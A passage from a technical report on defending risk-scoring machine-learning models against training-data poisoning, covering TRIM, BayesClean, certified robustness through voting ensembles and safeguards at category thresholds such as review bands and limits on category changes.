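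If the 10% is relative to the clean score, the result is good for civilians, because a score of 0.1 could rise no higher than 0.11. With thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6, only transmitters that scored between about 0.27 and 0.3, or between about 0.55 and 0.6, could move up a category.

Rogue agents want low scores, and the published sentence does not rule out that the defence let their scores fall. It would still be true if a hostile transmitter's risk had dropped from 0.9 to 0.2. Weerasinghe and colleagues may have meant changes in either direction, since they describe the undefended model's risks as "altered", but they do not say so. Rerunning their published code would show whether the defence also prevents such drops.

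The MSE gives some reason for doubt. The defence's 20.5% reduction would return the error to the clean model's level only if the stronger attack had raised the undefended MSE by about 26%. If the attack raised it much more, the defended scores must also have shifted, and any large shifts would have to be downward. The paper doesn't report how much the MSE rose.

TRIM's poor result is surprising because its MSE in the original evaluation was within 1% of the clean model's. Weerasinghe and colleagues found a likely reason in the code, which added the poisoned rows after the clean ones. TRIM began by fitting the model to the first n rows instead of a random selection, so its first fit used exactly the clean data. They shuffled the rows before running TRIM. It still helped on house prices, with an MSE 38% to 70% below the undefended model's, but not on the transmitters. Anyone who tests a defence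 that starts from part of the data should shuffle the rows too.

The number of features seems to matter a lot. On a computer-performance dataset with six features, RANSAC cut the MSE by 70% to 83%, and every other defence also helped. The transmitters have 111 features. An owner therefore cannot choose a defence by its average result across datasets.

Without poisoning, all the defences performed about as well as the undefended model. Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the data, since a linear model can learn the same line without part of its training set. They measured only the MSE, so some transmitters close to a threshold may still have changed category.

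### When poisoned examples resemble clean ones

An attacker who expects a defence has a reason to avoid obvious outliers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested defences against attacks in which the attacker accepts a smaller effect to make the poisoned examples harder to detect. They used four datasets (loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances), varied the poisoning rate from 0% to 45% and averaged the results over ten random splits. The attacker did not know which defence the owner used.

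When the attack was weighted mainly towards avoiding detection, most of the defences gave a larger test error than no defence. Some also failed against the most aggressive attack, where the poisoned examples should be easiest to find, and helped only at poisoning rates below about 15%. Defences for neural networks generally did worse than those for linear models.

Attacks that are harder to detect also do less damage to an undefended model, so "worse than no defence" can mean that the defence added to a modest error. Even so, an owner cannot install one of these methods as a harmless precaution.

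Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute the failures to much the same effect shown in the worked example's table. As the poisoning rate rises, the model moves towards the poisoned examples until the clean ones have the larger errors. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though it had been given the correct number of poisoned points. If the owner has to guess that number and guesses too high, TRIM discards honest data. In a security system, the honest examples with the largest errors could well be the rare threats that the model most needs to learn.

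The researchers propose a defence called BayesClean, which does not need the number of poisoned examples. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each training example a predicted label μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The variance has two parts:

σ² = (estimated noise in the labels) + (uncertainty about the weights)

BayesClean accepts examples whose labels are close to μ, flags those somewhat further away for inspection and rejects the rest. The owner fixes the two boundaries in advance as multiples of σ. The researchers used the same multiples for every dataset and poisoning rate, and they rejected the flagged examples instead of having someone inspect them.

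Poisoned labels that disagree with the clean ones raise the estimated noise, so the range of accepted labels widens as the poisoning rate rises. BayesClean then accepts more poisoned data but discards less clean data, which may be why its results were steadier than those of competing defences. It improved on most of them at poisoning rates above 20% to 30%, but was only competitive at lower rates against aggressive attacks.

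The published rule accepts an example if |y| is at most |μ + cσ|, where y is the label and c the chosen multiple. This is a problem for risk scores because, if labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the rule accepts every label below the prediction, however far below. A false label of 0 on a dangerous entity would always pass. The text describes a range on both sides of the prediction, so the formula is probably a notation error, but anyone who implements the method should instead check that |y − μ| is at most cσ.

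The study reports error on test data, not changes of category, and its attacks were not designed to beat a particular defence. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that defences supported only by experiments are often easy to get around, so even BayesClean's results may be optimistic.

### Proving that an entity stays on one side of a threshold

Certified robustness replaces the experiment with a proof. A certificate for one entity guarantees that its score stays on the same side of a threshold under any attack that changes at most R training examples.

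The simplest certificate comes from a vote. A fixed rule splits the training data into T separate parts, where T is an odd number, and the owner trains one model on each part. The entity's score is the median of the T scores. Because each training example belongs to only one part, changing one example can affect only one model. If m of the models put the entity on the correct side of the threshold, then

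R = m − (T + 1)/2

Suppose nine models give a transmitter the scores 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.73, 0.75 and 0.78, and the threshold for "high" is 0.6. The median is 0.70, and eight models score the transmitter above the threshold, so R = 8 − 5 = 3. Even if an attacker completely controls three of those eight models, the other five still give scores above 0.6, so the median stays above the threshold. For a category with a threshold on each side, the owner calculates R for both and takes the smaller value.

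The certificate depends on the number of votes, not on the margin. If five models score an entity at 0.75 and four score it at 0.55, its median of 0.75 is well within its category, but R is 0.

An owner who suspects that the data is already poisoned can still use the certificate. It covers every training set that differs from the current one in at most R examples. If the attacker changed no more than R examples, the clean data is one of those sets, and models trained on it would have put the entity on the same side of the threshold.

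Combining certificates with simulated attacks also gives a range for how many entities an attack could reclassify in the worst case. If 300 of 1,000 entities have certificates for at least ten changed examples, no attack that changes ten examples can reclassify more than 700. A simulated attack gives the lower bound. The range may be wide, because an entity without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

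### What a certificate costs

Even when all T models agree, R is only (T − 1)/2, so the defence needs at least 2k + 1 models to withstand k changes. Each model then has very little training data. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 training examples.

| Changed examples | Models needed | Examples per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 21 | About 48 |
| 40 (4%) | 81 | About 12 |
| 200 (20%) | 401 | 2 or 3 |

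More data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the number of models has to grow with the data. To certify the radio network against its 125 poisoned examples, the owner would need 251 models, and each would have to learn 111 features from two or three transmitters.

The calculation assumes that one changed example can ruin the model trained on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd relax this by working out how many changes each model can withstand. Their general method retrains the model with each example left out in turn, so it covers only deletions. The method is still useful when an attacker can add examples but not remove any, because deleting the additions restores the clean data.

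Their best result at 1% corruption, certificates for half of the test predictions, depends on this restriction. It comes from two datasets, on house prices and life expectancy, and from models trained on overlapping parts of the data. The result at 4% corruption, certificates for 30% of the house price predictions, also covers additions. For this result, the prediction is the median price of the most similar houses in the training data, and each added house can displace at most one of them.

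Splitting the data reduced the share of predictions within the required limits by up to 28%, before allowing for any attack. A predicted house price had to stay within 15% of the true price, so the result measures both accuracy and stability. An operator assigning risk categories would instead use the thresholds on either side of the entity's current score as limits. More entities might then qualify, including some whose category is stable but wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test this.

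Some limits on certificates apply to every method. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) considers an attacker who targets a particular entity and can replace some of the training examples. If the share of examples the attacker can replace shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, certificates are possible for any class of models that can learn the task perfectly without an attacker. If the share stays constant, at 5% for example, the attacker can make nearly every targeted prediction wrong in some problems, including simple linear classification. Certificates are therefore most promising where an attacker can affect only a limited number of examples in a large dataset, and least promising for sensor networks, where the attacker may control a fixed share of the devices.

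Other methods certify a single model without splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* bounds the share of predictions that leave a "safe set" of outputs. If an owner defined each entity's safe set as its current category, this would be an upper bound on the reclassification rate under the assumed attacker. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) states that earlier methods of this kind for neural networks rely on approximations that make their certificates incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify a safe prediction.

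### How voting performs against real attacks

An ensemble, a group of models that vote, may help in practice even when an attack is too large for any guarantee. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) tested ensembles of 3 to 33 models against attacks that relabel members of the class the system is supposed to catch, changing 2% to 11% of the training examples. With 33 models, a certificate, or proof that the vote will stay the same, can cover at most 16 changed examples, but even the weakest attack on the spam data changed about 54.

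They report recall, which is closer than the MSE to what an operator needs, because a fall in recall means dangerous entities have dropped below the threshold. The table gives their averages for the spam data.

| Model | Spam emails caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Single model, clean data | 918 |
| Single model, poisoned data | 804 |
| Ensemble, examples split by a fixed rule | 818 |
| Ensemble, suspicious examples grouped together | 824 |
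| Single model, all poisoned examples removed | 874 |

The best ensemble recovered 20 of the 114 lost emails. It did better at poisoning rates of 6% or more, where it recovered 47 on average. At rates up to 5%, the ensembles that sort examples by suspicion made the results slightly worse on average. These figures probably overstate how well the ensembles would work in practice, because the researchers chose the criteria for "suspicious" separately for each attack, and a real owner would not know which attack to expect.

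On a dataset of molecules, a voting ensemble did worse than a single poisoned model. The ensemble identified 722 of every 1,000 molecules in the target class, even with information about which examples were poisoned, while the single model identified 793. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size and the concentration of poisoned examples in a few clusters. Model owners should therefore compare an ensemble with a single model on their own data before adopting the ensemble.

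In both datasets, the attack hardly changed precision (the share of alerts that are correct), so an owner who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed it.

### Safeguards at the threshold

The defences described so far all act on the training data or the model. An operator can also put checks around the categories themselves, and these checks work with any model. There is almost no direct evidence on how well they stop poisoning, but we can calculate some of their drawbacks and limits.

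A *review band* sends every entity whose score is close to a threshold to a human reviewer instead of treating it automatically. In the worked example with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.7, a band of 0.05 on each side would send a third of the 1,000 entities to review before any attack. If the poisoning is a tenth as strong as in the original attack, 46 entities cross a threshold, and a reviewer would see all of them because their new scores are within the band. The full attack moves 372 entities across a threshold, but only about 135 of them end up within the band. All 167 entities that leave the "high" category end up outside it, with scores between 0.51 and 0.57.

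A review band thus defends against small shifts, and the amount of review it requires depends on how many entities score near the threshold. In the 2022 data on software flaws, a band of one percentage point on each side of a typical threshold would have sent only about 540 of 192,035 flaws to review. The edges of the band are also thresholds, since an entity that moves from just inside the band to just below it escapes review. Nobody appears to have tested a review band against poisoning. BayesClean flags training examples in a similar way, but its designers did not test the inspection step.

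Before releasing a retrained model, an owner can score the same current entities with it and with a frozen earlier model, then build a reclassification table from the results. This requires little more than storing the old model and running it again. The comparison would have shown the total effect of the attack that Zhan and colleagues spread over 15 rounds of retraining.

The owner cannot tell from the table alone whether a change is an attack or an improvement, as it was with version 3 of EPSS. The owner needs to compare the changes with how much clean models usually disagree, and have someone examine a sample of the entities that moved. A frozen model also becomes less accurate over time, and the comparison is misleading if an attacker poisoned the frozen model too.

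*Fixed test entities* have categories that a person has verified, and the owner checks after each retraining that those categories have not changed. If an attack reclassifies a share ρ of all entities, the chance that m randomly chosen test entities all keep their categories is roughly (1 − ρ)^m. If an attack reclassifies 5% of entities, 100 random test entities will miss it less than 1% of the time. If it instead reclassifies half of a group that makes up 1% of the population, 100 random test entities will miss it about 60% of the time, and it would take about 600 to reduce that to 5%. Ten test entities from the group itself would miss it only about once in a thousand times.

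It therefore makes sense to choose test entities group by group, with extra ones near the thresholds. The owner pays to verify them, keeps them out of the training data and replaces them as behaviour changes. They should also stay secret, because an attacker who knows them can try to poison the model without affecting them. The closest evidence concerns DUTI, a defence that uses a small set of trusted examples to find bad training data. DUTI did well in most of the tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues but poorly on house prices. These results support using trusted data in general, but the tests did not evaluate category checks.

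Finally, an owner can set a *limit on category changes* and hold back any new model that exceeds it. A natural limit is how much clean models ordinarily disagree with each other. In the worked example this is about 30%, which would stop the full attack but not the weaker one. Separate limits for upward and downward moves would make it easier to detect an attacker who wants lower scores.

A limit on category changes that is too strict blocks real improvements. A 1% limit would have held back version 3 of EPSS, which changed the priority of about 2.3% of flaws. A limit on each retraining also does not cap the total change, since 1% a week still allows about half of all entities to change category within a year. The limit should therefore also apply to the difference between each new release and the frozen model. The closest test of a limit on each retraining is the alarm filter on the industrial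 detectors of Kravchik and colleagues, which slowed the attacker but did not stop it.
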